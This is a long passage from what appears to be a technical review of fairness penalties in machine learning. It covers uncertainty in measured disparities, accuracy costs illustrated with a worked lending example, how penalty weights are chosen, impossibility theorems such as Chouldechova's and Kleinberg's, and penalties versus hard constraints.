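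Cooper and colleagues conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair after accounting for this variation, and that methods for improving fairness are often unnecessary. The first claim is plausible for the gaps they measured, but the second is too strong. They compared error rates, which can be equal without statistical parity, and merged all non-white defendants into one group, which can hide differences among them. The people for whom the system makes no prediction also still need a decision. On the Adult dataset, the first version's error rate for those people would have been close to 40%.

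Their results give a good reason to distrust comparisons based on a few training runs. Each group's error rate varied widely among the single models, so if an analyst trains ten and reports the fairest, its apparent fairness is partly due to luck.

Fairness constraints don't remove the variation in disparity that comes from random differences in training data. In *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, Roy and Mohapatra (2023) trained a linear classifier 200 times on artificial data. Each run had the same limit on unfairness, starting point and test data, but a different random stream of training records. The average disparity was 0.025, but one run in 40 had a disparity above 0.042.

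Training a model 200 times takes a lot of computation, so researchers developed a way to estimate the spread from a single pass through the data. The computer keeps many copies of the model and updates all of them with each new record, but multiplies each copy's step by its own random number with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The copies drift apart about as much as separately trained models would. The middle 95% of the copies' disparities, measured on a small held-out set, gives a confidence interval.

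Roy and Mohapatra prove that this works for linear classifiers as the amount of data grows, and leave neural networks to future work. Every copy uses the same held-out people, so the interval omits the sampling error from having only a few of them.

### Meeting an unfairness budget

Panero and colleagues study both kinds of variation together, using a regression with an unfairness budget r. They first remove from the ordinary inputs everything that a linear regression can predict from race, sex and age, so that an input such as a postcode can't stand in for race in that way. They then predict the outcome from the protected attributes and what is left of the other inputs, and penalise only the coefficients of the protected attributes. The constraint is

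(variance of predictions due to protected attributes) / (total variance of predictions) ≤ r

With r = 0.05, protected attributes can account for at most 5% of the variation in predictions. With r = 0, predictions are uncorrelated with the protected attributes, which is a weaker condition than statistical parity unless the data follow a normal distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes, r limits a similar share, based on how well the model fits the data.

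They estimate the uncertainty in two ways. The first is a nested bootstrap:

1. Resample the whole dataset and split it into training and validation parts.
2. Resample the training part many times and fit a model with budget r to each resample.
3. Measure each model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat from the start, then examine the whole collection of results.

The second approach is Bayesian. The penalty becomes a prior that pulls the protected attributes' coefficients towards zero, and the posterior describes which values of the coefficients remain plausible. Each draw from the posterior has its own level of unfairness. This approach suits an analyst who wants to know whether one particular model complies. The bootstrap is better for a regulator who wants to know whether a procedure usually produces compliant models.

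In the Bayesian simulations, the point estimate of the model's unfairness exactly equalled the allowed limit, yet the probability that the model was less fair than requested could exceed one half. When protected attributes were more strongly correlated with the other inputs, some plausible values of its unfairness were 50% above the limit. Panero and colleagues attribute the excess to Jensen's inequality, which also inflates the absolute gap.

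A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose there is one protected attribute, its estimated effect is a with a standard error of σ, and unfairness is proportional to the square of the effect. The true effect is larger than a with probability one half. It could also be more negative than −a, which is just as unfair. The total probability of exceeding the budget is

1/2 + Φ(−2a/σ)

which is 52% if a equals σ and 66% if a is half of σ. With three protected attributes whose combined estimated effect equals one standard error, it is about 87%. A strict budget makes a small compared with σ, so the strictest budgets are the hardest to be sure of meeting.

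The real data were records of 20,800 law students, used to predict undergraduate grades, and of 5,855 COMPAS defendants. For the law students, the intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring budgets. For COMPAS, the intervals for budgets of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped, although the point estimates were far apart. The unconstrained COMPAS model already meets the 0.5 budget, so the overlap is between a fairly strict model and an effectively unconstrained one.

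Panero and colleagues infer from the overlapping intervals that the two models can't be distinguished. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because both models are fitted to the same data and their errors tend to be correlated. If one fitted both to every resample, the stricter model would almost always depend less on the protected attributes. The overlap does show that neither model's true level of unfairness is well known.

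They also warn that a fairness penalty can make confidence intervals misleadingly narrow. If a penalty halves every estimate, a coefficient of 0.40 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.70 becomes 0.20 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.35. The new interval is half as wide, but nobody has learned more about the attribute's effect. The interval still excludes zero, so an analyst can't choose a budget by tightening the penalty until race or sex stops being statistically significant.

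The accuracy of the intervals also depends on how they are calculated. In simulated linear regressions, a standard bootstrap gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 89% to 94% of the time. A double bootstrap, which uses a second round of resampling to correct the first, was closer to 95% on average, but its intervals were about 60% wider. For logistic regression, the standard bootstrap was better. Resampling the prediction errors gave intervals about 20 times too wide.

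To compare training procedures, Panero and colleagues suggest an asymmetric score called the pinball loss. If a model's measured unfairness is v and the target is r, the loss is

τ(v − r) if v is above r, and (1 − τ)(r − v) if it is below

With τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes exceeding the target nine times as heavily as undershooting it by the same amount. If the target is 0.10, a procedure that gives 0.08 or 0.12 equally often has an average loss of 0.010, while one that gives 0.05 or 0.09 equally often has an average loss of 0.003. The second is better even though its results are just as spread out. The small penalty for being fairer than necessary reflects that extra fairness may reduce accuracy.

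They advise training to a target stricter than the legal or ethical threshold. If the threshold is 0.10 and the unfairness of trained models varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.02, a target of about 0.067 would keep 95% of models within the threshold. Applying the threshold to an upper confidence bound on the disparity has the same effect.

### What an uncertainty-aware penalty could repair

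An evidence gate would reduce one kind of overfitting, because a very small penalty for a gap among ten people does little to make the model fit the noise in that gap.

However, no penalty calculated from training counts can detect memorisation. Once the small lender has approved six of the ten people in group B, the Duong–Conrad penalty is about 0.09λ. The counts, and therefore the penalty, are the same whether the model has learned to credit a steady rent record or to approve two people from one bakery.

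Calculating δ and s on separate data would expose the memorisation. But using only half of the small lender's applicants would raise s from about 0.19 to 0.32 and weaken the penalty's push at a disparity of 0.20 from 0.85λ to 0.73λ. The separate data should affect only the penalty weight, as in Cotter and colleagues' method, because if gradient descent used the data to adjust every parameter, the model could memorise those people too.

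The uncertainty term could also include the variation between training runs, which the Duong–Conrad formula omits. This would mean training several models, measuring each one's disparity on the same held-out people, and adding the variance of the results to the sampling variance. If the lenders' models varied as much as Roy and Mohapatra's, the large lender's standard error would rise from 0.016 to about 0.018. The small lender's would stay at 0.16 because its sampling error is much larger than the variation between runs.

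## How much accuracy does a fairness penalty cost, and how is its weight chosen?

A fairness penalty lowers accuracy when it changes decisions that were more likely to be right than wrong. The size of the drop depends on how many decisions have to change and on the model's confidence in them. In published tests, the drop ranges from zero to about 16 percentage points.

### When equal approval rates must cost accuracy

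Suppose the large lender's records sort applicants into four levels of risk:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 | 200 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 200 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 300 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 300 |

The most accurate policy approves everyone in the top two rows, which is 60% of one group and 40% of the other. In each group, 75% of the decisions are right.

To equalise the rates, the lender could approve 200 of the people in group B who have a 40% chance of repaying. Approving them is right 40% of the time, compared with 60% for rejecting them, so the lender makes 40 fewer correct decisions out of 11,000, and accuracy falls from 75% to 74.6%. In general, reversing the best decision about someone whose chance of repaying is p reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|.

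The lender could instead reject 2,000 people from group A who have a 60% chance of repaying, but that would reduce accuracy ten times as much, because group A is ten times as large. The overall figure also doesn't show how the loss is divided between the groups. Within group B, accuracy falls from 75% to 71%.

Enforcing statistical parity can reduce accuracy more when predictions are better. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it would approve 55% of group A and 45% of group B. To close this gap, it would have to approve 100 people from group B who are certain to default, which would lower accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The gap is half as large as before, but closing it lowers accuracy by two and a half times as much. Enforcing equal opportunity would not lower this lender's accuracy, because perfect predictions already satisfy it.

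Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best possible decision rule for this kind of trade-off. For the gap in approval rates, the rule is to approve an applicant if

η > c + λ(η̄ − c̄)

Here η is the applicant's chance of repaying, c is the usual cut-off, η̄ is the chance that someone with this record belongs to group A, and c̄ is group A's share of all applicants. The rule raises the cut-off for applicants whose records suggest group A and lowers it for those whose records suggest group B. If the model's inputs include each applicant's group, the rule reduces to one cut-off per group.

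They also show that the loss in accuracy is a convex function of the reduction in the gap, so each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. How steeply the loss rises depends on how closely the features that predict repayment match those that predict group membership. In one of their examples, scores run from −1 to 1, everyone above 0 deserves approval, and everyone above t belongs to one of the two groups. The most accurate model has a disparity of 1 when t is 0, because group and merit coincide, but 0.67 when t is 0.5, which leaves less to correct.

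### Many models are almost equally accurate

The lender gave up only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy because the decisions it changed were close to 50-50. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to real data. It studies the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. To find the fairest model in the set, its algorithm starts from the most accurate predictions and reverses those that would narrow the gap if changed, beginning with the least certain. It stops when the gap closes or the tolerance is used up.

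On German credit records and a large set of health insurance records, this removed the whole gap in positive predictions and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the Adult census data, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points.

Models drawn at random from the same set were much less fair, so a company that selects for accuracy alone is unlikely to find the fairest option. Drawing many models and keeping one of the fairest sometimes helped. On the German data, with a tolerance of two points, a model at the fairest 2.5% mark had 46% less disparity than the most accurate model.

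These results show what is possible in principle, but ordinary training may not achieve it. Dai and colleagues define a model as any list of yes-or-no predictions, so some of their models may not correspond to any rule that a network or regression could learn. Their search also uses each person's group to decide whose prediction to reverse, which the law may not allow. A penalised model that isn't given each person's group has to change its predictions for everyone with similar records, which usually lowers accuracy more.

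Under discrimination law, a company can lose a disparate-impact case if the plaintiff finds a less discriminatory model that serves the business equally well. Where such claims remain available, a fairer model that is almost as accurate weakens the company's defence that the disparity was necessary for accuracy.

A lender may also be able to improve its predictions for the group it serves worst. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, points out that a trade-off in error rates is inevitable only if accuracy for the worst-off group can't be raised. It cites earlier work in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in their existing data.

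### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

All these accuracy losses are calculated as if the records were correct. Suppose 550 people in group B actually repaid, the same share as in group A, but a biased process recorded 100 of them as defaulters. A model that approves exactly those 550 would appear to make 100 mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.1%, while a model that reproduces the records would appear perfect despite wrongly rejecting those 100 people.

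In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this idea by simulation, because nobody has the unbiased outcomes for real data. They treated the COMPAS records as the truth, selected test cases so that both groups had equal rates of rearrest, and added bias to the labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

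The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' true rates are equal. When Wick and colleagues kept the actual difference in rearrest rates, enforcing equality reduced accuracy, even measured against the original labels, and helped only once they had added enough bias. They acknowledge that the argument can seem circular, although a model can be fair and still be useless if it guesses at random.

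They also found that two standard fairness methods, one of them a penalty, overcorrected when the training data left out many successful members of one group. The resulting models disadvantaged the other group when applied to new people. Applying the penalty to a large set of people without recorded outcomes fixed this. That set had the right mix of people, and the penalty could use it because statistical parity can be measured without outcomes.

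A lender can't tell from its own records which situation it is in. It would need outside evidence, such as an audit of how its staff record defaults, before treating a loss of measured accuracy as a gain.

### What the losses have been in practice

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy was lost by making models fairer in four programmes with limited places: mental health outreach to people recently released from jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for school crowdfunding projects. They measured each model's accuracy by its precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, and its fairness by comparing the share of cases needing help that it found in each group.

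Without correction, the share of people in need whom the Kansas models found was 40% to 100% higher among white people than among black people. Giving each group its own cut-off brought the ratio of the two shares close to one. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

Fairness may reduce accuracy less in these programmes than in most others. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when a programme selects only the highest-risk cases, the people just below the cut-off need help almost as often as those just above it, so swapping them barely reduces accuracy. A programme that selects a larger share of people might have to make bigger changes. Rodolfa and colleagues also adjusted cut-offs after training, so their results don't directly measure how much a penalty reduces accuracy.

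More recent tests by Narla, which also adjusted finished models, found a wider range of accuracy losses. On one dataset, the adjustment cut the disparity in positive predictions by about 96% for each of three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for a random forest. The losses ranged from 7.1 to 13.3 points on a medical dataset and were at most 3.5 on COMPAS and US census data. Another random forest lost 7.6 points while its disparity got worse. Some of these losses come from a change in what the decisions were optimised for, so they overstate how much accuracy is lost to fairness itself.

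Methods that act during training have lost less accuracy in some tests. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) found accuracy differences of at most six percentage points on five datasets, and none on two of them. Incremona and colleagues' mutual information penalty lowered accuracy by two percentage points on the Dutch census.

A fairness penalty can worsen calibration as well as accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gradually raised the weight of a penalty on imbalance in logistic regression. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. As the weight rose, imbalance fell, but the scores became less well calibrated, so a predicted 70% was less likely to match a 70% outcome rate. A lender that uses its scores to set interest rates would notice this even if few approvals changed.

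### Trade-off curves and their error bars

An analyst can see the whole trade-off by training models with many different values of λ and plotting each model's disparity against its accuracy. The ideal curve shows the smallest disparity that any model of a given type can achieve at each level of accuracy.

In practice, the curve also depends on how well the penalty works. Liu and colleagues found that many penalties keep the gap small when accuracy is low, but the gap widens quickly as accuracy rises. At high accuracy, some penalised models were less fair than a network trained with no penalty.

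Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, reduced the computing time needed to trace the curve by training a single network that takes λ as an extra input. They drew new random values of λ throughout training, so the network learned how to behave at every setting. The other methods in the paper needed about 40 models per curve, at roughly 100 minutes each, while the single network took 105 minutes in total.

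They also showed why the curve needs error bars. They tested the same COMPAS model on two samples of people and got two visibly different curves. An analyst who thought the curves came from different methods would have wrongly concluded that one method was better.

Their error bars come from data on people held out of training. For each λ, they calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy and an upper bound on its disparity. If a model is at least 70% accurate and has a disparity of at most 0.10, the lowest achievable disparity at 70% accuracy can't be above 0.10. The lower end of the interval is harder to establish, because a better model than theirs might exist. They train two additional models in the ordinary way and, if either does better, extend the interval down to include it. This check is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the interval contains the lowest achievable disparity,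 since all three models could be far from the best.

These intervals showed which results were worse than chance would explain. Such results made up 45% of those from adversarial debiasing and 33% of those from one common penalty, but only 3% of those from a method that estimates the distribution of scores more smoothly. The shape of the curve also varied by dataset. Models could get close to equality much more easily on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, than on COMPAS. On the CelebA photographs, the disparity rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%.

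The intervals can be far wider than the loss of accuracy they are meant to measure. In the example, the true loss from parity was 0.4 percentage points, but if the large lender holds out 1,100 applicants, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about four percentage points on accuracy. The disparity has a margin of about 0.10 even with the usual large-sample formula.

Comparing both models on the same 1,100 people is more precise, because only about 20 decisions differ. Even then, the standard error of the estimated loss is 0.4 points, as large as the loss itself. A test that shows no significant loss may therefore have included too few people to detect one. For the same reason, Rodolfa and colleagues' limit of one percentage point is more informative than their finding that the losses were not statistically significant.

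### A separate weight for each group

With several groups, one penalty weight may be too strong for some and too weak for others. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each group its own weight. They used the records of 67,901 US patients with kidney disease to predict who would progress in 2019 to end-stage disease, which requires dialysis or a transplant. Early warning can allow doctors to slow the disease, so the researchers focused on sensitivity, the share of patients reaching end-stage disease whom the model identified. They compared Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients with white patients, and did not use race or ethnicity to make the predictions.

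To choose the weights, they drew many random sets on a logarithmic scale, trained a model with each, and scored the results on held-out patients. The score to minimise is

α · (unfairness / unfairness without a penalty) + (1 − α) · (accuracy lost / (accuracy without a penalty − 0.5))

Unfairness counts only when a group's sensitivity is below that of white patients. The analyst still has to choose α, whose meaning isn't obvious. The unpenalised model was 95% accurate, so removing all the unfairness is worth 45 percentage points of accuracy at α = 0.5, and five points even at α = 0.1.

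Thirty versions of the score led to only a few distinct sets of weights. The table shows four of these sets and an existing method that limits unfairness during training.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Mean gap | Black | Asian | Hispanic non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Weights 1 | 95% | 39% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Weights 2 | 95% | 32% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
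| Weights 3 | 95% | 27% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Weights 4 | 90% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Existing method | 96% | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first set of weights removed the gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients with almost no loss of accuracy, but Asian patients, who made up 2% of the sample, still had a gap of 0.10. The other sets reduced that gap further, but the resulting models identified fewer patients overall.

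Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 4% of patients reached end-stage disease. A model that predicted it for nobody would be about 96% accurate, slightly better than the unpenalised model. The existing method misses 86% of the patients who need help, even though it scores best on both accuracy and fairness.

About 100 Asian patients reached end-stage disease, so a gap of 0.10 corresponds to about ten people and has a standard error of nearly 0.05. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. One table gives a sensitivity of 38% for both Black and white patients without a penalty, while another gives a gap of six percentage points between them. Nakamoto and colleagues excluded American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients because there were too few of them.

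In simulations with moderately large groups, the method reduced unfairness by eight percentage points and accuracy by three. When all the groups were small, it reduced both by seven points. In the lender example, by contrast, correcting a small group reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because the lender could change decisions for group B alone. A model that isn't given people's group membership must also change its predictions for the many other people whose records look similar.

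### The weight below which nothing changes

Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, asked how large a penalty must be to have any effect. In their model, selecting a person brings an institution a benefit y, which is negative for people it would rather reject. The institution chooses whom to select so as to maximise its total benefit minus λ times the disparity. They prove that it changes its policy only if λ is greater than the smallest value of

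(group's share of the population) × |y|

among the people whose decisions could be reversed to narrow the gap.

If the large lender cares only about accuracy, y is 2p − 1. It can narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy by reconsidering applicants in group B who have a 40% chance of repaying. Group B's share is 1/11 and |y| is 0.2 for these applicants, so the threshold is 1/11 × 0.2 = 0.018. The lender changes its decisions only when the penalty's weight is above that threshold, and it then closes the gap completely because group B has enough of these applicants.

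In Montaseri and Gohari's example, with two equal groups and benefits of −2, −1 and 2, the penalty has no effect when its weight is below 0.5, has a partial effect between 0.5 and 1, and achieves full equality above 1. They found the same pattern in data on law students, where a weight of 0.05 achieved full equality but 0.03 did not.

A squared penalty works differently because its slope shrinks as the gap narrows. The lender would change nothing at weights below 0.045, and at a weight of 0.1 it would narrow the gap only to about 0.09. No finite weight would close the gap completely, because the slope falls to zero at equality. The same is true of the Bayesian average for the small lender.

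The theorem assumes a limited number of possible benefits, none of them zero. With thousands of applicants, somebody is almost always close to the cut-off, so the threshold is close to zero. In a group of ten, the threshold can be substantial. For example, if six rejected applicants have chances spread randomly between 0 and 50%, the highest of these chances will be about seven percentage points below the cut-off on average.

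Gradient descent also smooths the effect but does not remove it. With log loss and soft rates, any positive weight raises group B's predicted probabilities a little, but not necessarily past the cut-off. If the model can treat the groups separately, the predicted probability for applicants with a 40% chance reaches 50% at a weight of about 0.036.

A penalty that shrinks under uncertainty needs a larger λ to pass the same threshold. The table's values are calculated from each penalty's slope at a disparity of 0.20, assuming the small and large lenders have the same mix of applicants.

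| Penalty | Slope for the small lender | λ needed to change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00λ | 0.018 |
| Duong–Conrad | 0.85λ | 0.021 |
| Bayesian average | 0.78λ | 0.023 |
| SAFER (evidence gate) | 0.02λ | 0.9 |

The Duong–Conrad penalty barely raises the threshold, whereas the evidence gate raises it fiftyfold. At λ = 0.5, SAFER would lead the large lender to narrow its gap, but the small lender would change nothing. Raising λ to 1 would exceed the small lender's threshold, but any group with strong evidence of a disparity would then face a penalty about 50 times as strong as the small lender's.

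The penalty is most likely to have no effect when the whole dataset is small. A small group in a large dataset is at less risk, because the threshold depends on the group's share of the population, while the evidence depends mainly on its number of people. Ten people among 11,000 provide about as little evidence as ten among 110, but their threshold is a hundred times lower, so even SAFER would need a weight of only about 0.009.

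Because the necessary weight can vary this much, a default such as λ = 1 has no special meaning. It is better to try weights on a logarithmic scale, as Nakamoto and colleagues did, and count how many decisions change for each group on held-out data. If none change for a small group, the analyst should raise that group's own weight before concluding that fairness does not reduce accuracy.

### Penalties for language models

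Most of these measurements come from tables of personal records. Researchers have begun to use similar penalties with language models, but fewer measurements exist for them, and "accuracy" often means something different.

*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) adapts a model that processes images and text to diagnose glaucoma. It penalizes the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, with penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Training uses soft accuracy, which is based on predicted probabilities, while the evaluation counts actual diagnoses. Like other worst-group penalties, this one can easily pick out a small group by chance, and only 4.3% of the people in the data are Hispanic.

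Chatbots usually learn from a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score answers. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines a reward model as fair if its average score is nearly equal across social groups. However, the groups have different prompts, so the averages could differ because some groups' prompts are harder to answer well. A penalty on the difference would then correct for difficulty as if it were bias.

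*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) treats rewards as a resource to share out, and either adds a fairness term to the training objective or multiplies the objective by it. Multiplying makes the effective weight on fairness depend on how well the model is doing, so the weight can change during training even if the analyst changes no settings.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains reward models under constraints such as statistical parity and equalized odds. It reports that this reduces bias while maintaining or improving quality, and it gives guarantees about how the reward model's trade-off carries over to the language model trained on it. Fairness and quality could plausibly improve together for the reason Wick and colleagues gave. A reward model's accuracy is its agreement with human judgments, and if those judgments favour some groups, agreeing with them less can make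 the model better.

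## What stays difficult when there is plenty of data?

With a million applicants in each group, s is close to zero and the Duong–Conrad penalty becomes λδ, an ordinary penalty on the measured disparity. The fairness criterion that δ is based on may still conflict with another that matters just as much, or training may fail to find the model the analyst wanted. The records may also be wrong, and the groups may be so broad that they hide disparities within them.

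### Criteria that cannot all hold

The large lender sorted applicants into four risk levels, with a 90%, 60%, 40% or 10% chance of repaying. These scores are calibrated, so 60% of the applicants with a score of 60% repay, whichever group they belong to. The groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that repays, are 55% for group A and 45% for group B. If the lender approves everyone in the top two levels, the results are as follows.

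| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60% | 40% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 75% | 75% |
| Applicants who would repay and get approved | 82% | 67% |
| Applicants who would default and get approved | 33% | 18% |

This policy satisfies predictive parity but not equal opportunity. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave a formula that connects these figures:

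FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

Here p is the base rate, and the table's second, third and fourth rows give the positive predictive value (PPV), true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their FPRs must be proportional to p/(1 − p). This ratio is 1.22 for group A and 0.82 for group B, so group A's FPR would be about 1.5 times group B's. The FPRs can be equal only if the lender never approves a defaulter or never approves anyone who would repay.

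Chouldechova used the formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the scores were about equally calibrated for both groups. Yet 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Under the formula, the difference in base rates made some gap unavoidable. With equal PPVs and TPRs, it alone would have made the black FPR about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mainly because COMPAS also labelled more of the black reoffenders high-risk (72% against 52%).

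Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a cut-off. They require calibration within each group and the same average score in both groups, separately among people who would repay and among people who would default. All three conditions can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

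The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, or

y = p · (1 − x + y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of p. That is possible only if y is 0 and x is 1, which means perfect prediction. For the large lender, x is 0.70 in group A and 0.63 in group B.

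Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. But "nearly" can cover a wide range. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying conflicting criteria once the researchers allowed small disparities. It concludes that the theorems often overstate the conflict in practice.

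A bound from Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, shows how much room the large lender has. For yes-or-no decisions,

gap in approval rates + gap in error rates ≥ |p_A − p_B| · (TPR − FPR)

where the gap in error rates is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. For the large lender, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.48, or about 0.05, while the left-hand side is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The theorem therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the lender's unfairness by these two measures.

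The lender could get close to the bound by rejecting a random quarter of the group A applicants with a 60% chance of repaying and approving a random quarter of the group B applicants with a 40% chance. The two groups' error rates would then be almost equal, and their approval rates would differ by only five points. But 77% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 69% in group B, so predictive parity would no longer hold.

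The Duong–Conrad utility assumes that a fairness criterion has already been chosen. Under its original policy, the large lender scores 0.60 for statistical parity, 0.70 for equal opportunity and almost 1 for predictive parity, with s below 0.005 each time. More data would make each score more certain but would not help to choose between the criteria. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing by the harm that an error causes. Equal false positive rates suit decisions about detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Calibration suits a medical score when a doctor applies the same threshold to every patient.

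Adding more criteria does not guarantee fairness either. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' records differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list while the groups still differ by another criterion. This result is less serious than it sounds because their proof counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences nobody would object to.

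The conflict can also disappear if people change their behavior in response to the lender's policy. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. By Chouldechova's formula, an imperfect rule can do this only if it makes the groups' base rates equal, which takes time and depends on people reacting as the theory assumes.

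### Models that no penalty weight selects

The log loss of a logistic regression is convex, so gradient descent moves towards a single lowest value. The gap between two soft rates is not convex, because the logistic curve bends both ways, and a neural network's loss is not convex either. Training can therefore settle on a solution that is not the best one. It can also stall where the logistic curve is nearly flat. At a predicted probability of 1%, the curve's slope is only about 0.01, so if a model predicts with near certainty that group B's applicants will default, the penalty barely changes those predictions, however large the gap.

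Even an optimiser that always found the lowest total could miss the model that the lender wants. Take the two models from the earlier example of how λ works, X and Z, and add a third, Y:

| Model | Prediction loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Z | 0.53 | 0.05 |

A hard limit of 0.15 on the gap gives the lender model Y. No penalty weight λ leads to Y, because Y beats X only if λ is above 0.25 and beats Z only if λ is below 0.14. The penalty still switches straight from X to Z at λ = 0.2. The lender could match Y's gap of 0.12 with a slightly lower average loss, 0.516, by using X for a random 47% of applicants and Z for the rest, but then identical applicants could get different answers.

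Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain the general pattern in *Position*. On a plot of the lowest possible loss at each level of unfairness, a fixed penalty can reach only the points that a string pulled tight beneath the curve would touch. It skips any stretch where the curve bulges upwards. In their example, the loss is cos(x) and the unfairness is sin(x), for x between 0 and π/2. Any penalty weight below 1 gives an unfairness of 1, any weight above 1 gives 0, and no weight gives a value in between.

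Their alternative is to set a limit r and let the computer adjust the weight during training, as Cotter and colleagues did with separate data:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (U − r))

where U is the measured unfairness and η is a step size.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and adjustable weights on a task where the model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. With adjustable weights, 15 of 20 step sizes came that close, and the model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment shows only that finding one is hard. Adjusting the weight added about 5% to the training time of one run. The weight can also fail to settle, as happened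 in the cosine example until they damped its changes.

They also argue that a constraint makes organisations more accountable. A company that raises its limit from 0.05 to 0.10 has visibly relaxed a rule, whereas lowering λ can look like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty is more suitable when fairness is one preference among several and nobody has set a threshold.

Kliachkin and colleagues found a smaller difference between penalised and constrained models in a test where the protected attribute had several values. The penalised model performed about as well as three constrained ones, but only after preliminary runs to tune λ. It met every constraint on the training data but broke one on new data. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constraints have the same problem.

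Limiting a surrogate does little to limit real unfairness if the surrogate follows real decisions poorly. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) therefore combine hard limits with a surrogate that follows real decisions closely. They prove that if every soft decision is within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap in soft decisions is at most ε, then the gap in real decisions is at most ε + γ. For example, if γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the gap in real decisions is at most 0.07.

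They trained models on the Adult data and on records of law students, requiring a minimum ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions. When the surrogate was an ordinary logistic curve, the real ratio fell well short of the minimum. When the curve was 50 times as steep, the real ratio closely matched the minimum, and the steepness caused no trouble in training. A penalty was less predictable than this constraint. On the law data, a heavier penalty did not always make the model fairer, and the penalty reduced accuracy more than the constraint did. The comparison is slightly uneven because the penalty used the squared difference between the rates, while the constraint used their ratio.

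Khatti and colleagues also imposed limits on two fairness measures at once. On the law data, adding the second limit changed almost nothing. On Adult, the model was 81.4% accurate with one limit, 84.6% with the other and 75.7% with both. With both limits, it had probably learned to predict a low income for almost everyone, which satisfies both. According to Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 31% of men and 11% of women in the Adult data have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right for about 69% of men and 89% of women. The model with both limits was right for 69.3% and 88.8%.

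### Guessed group membership

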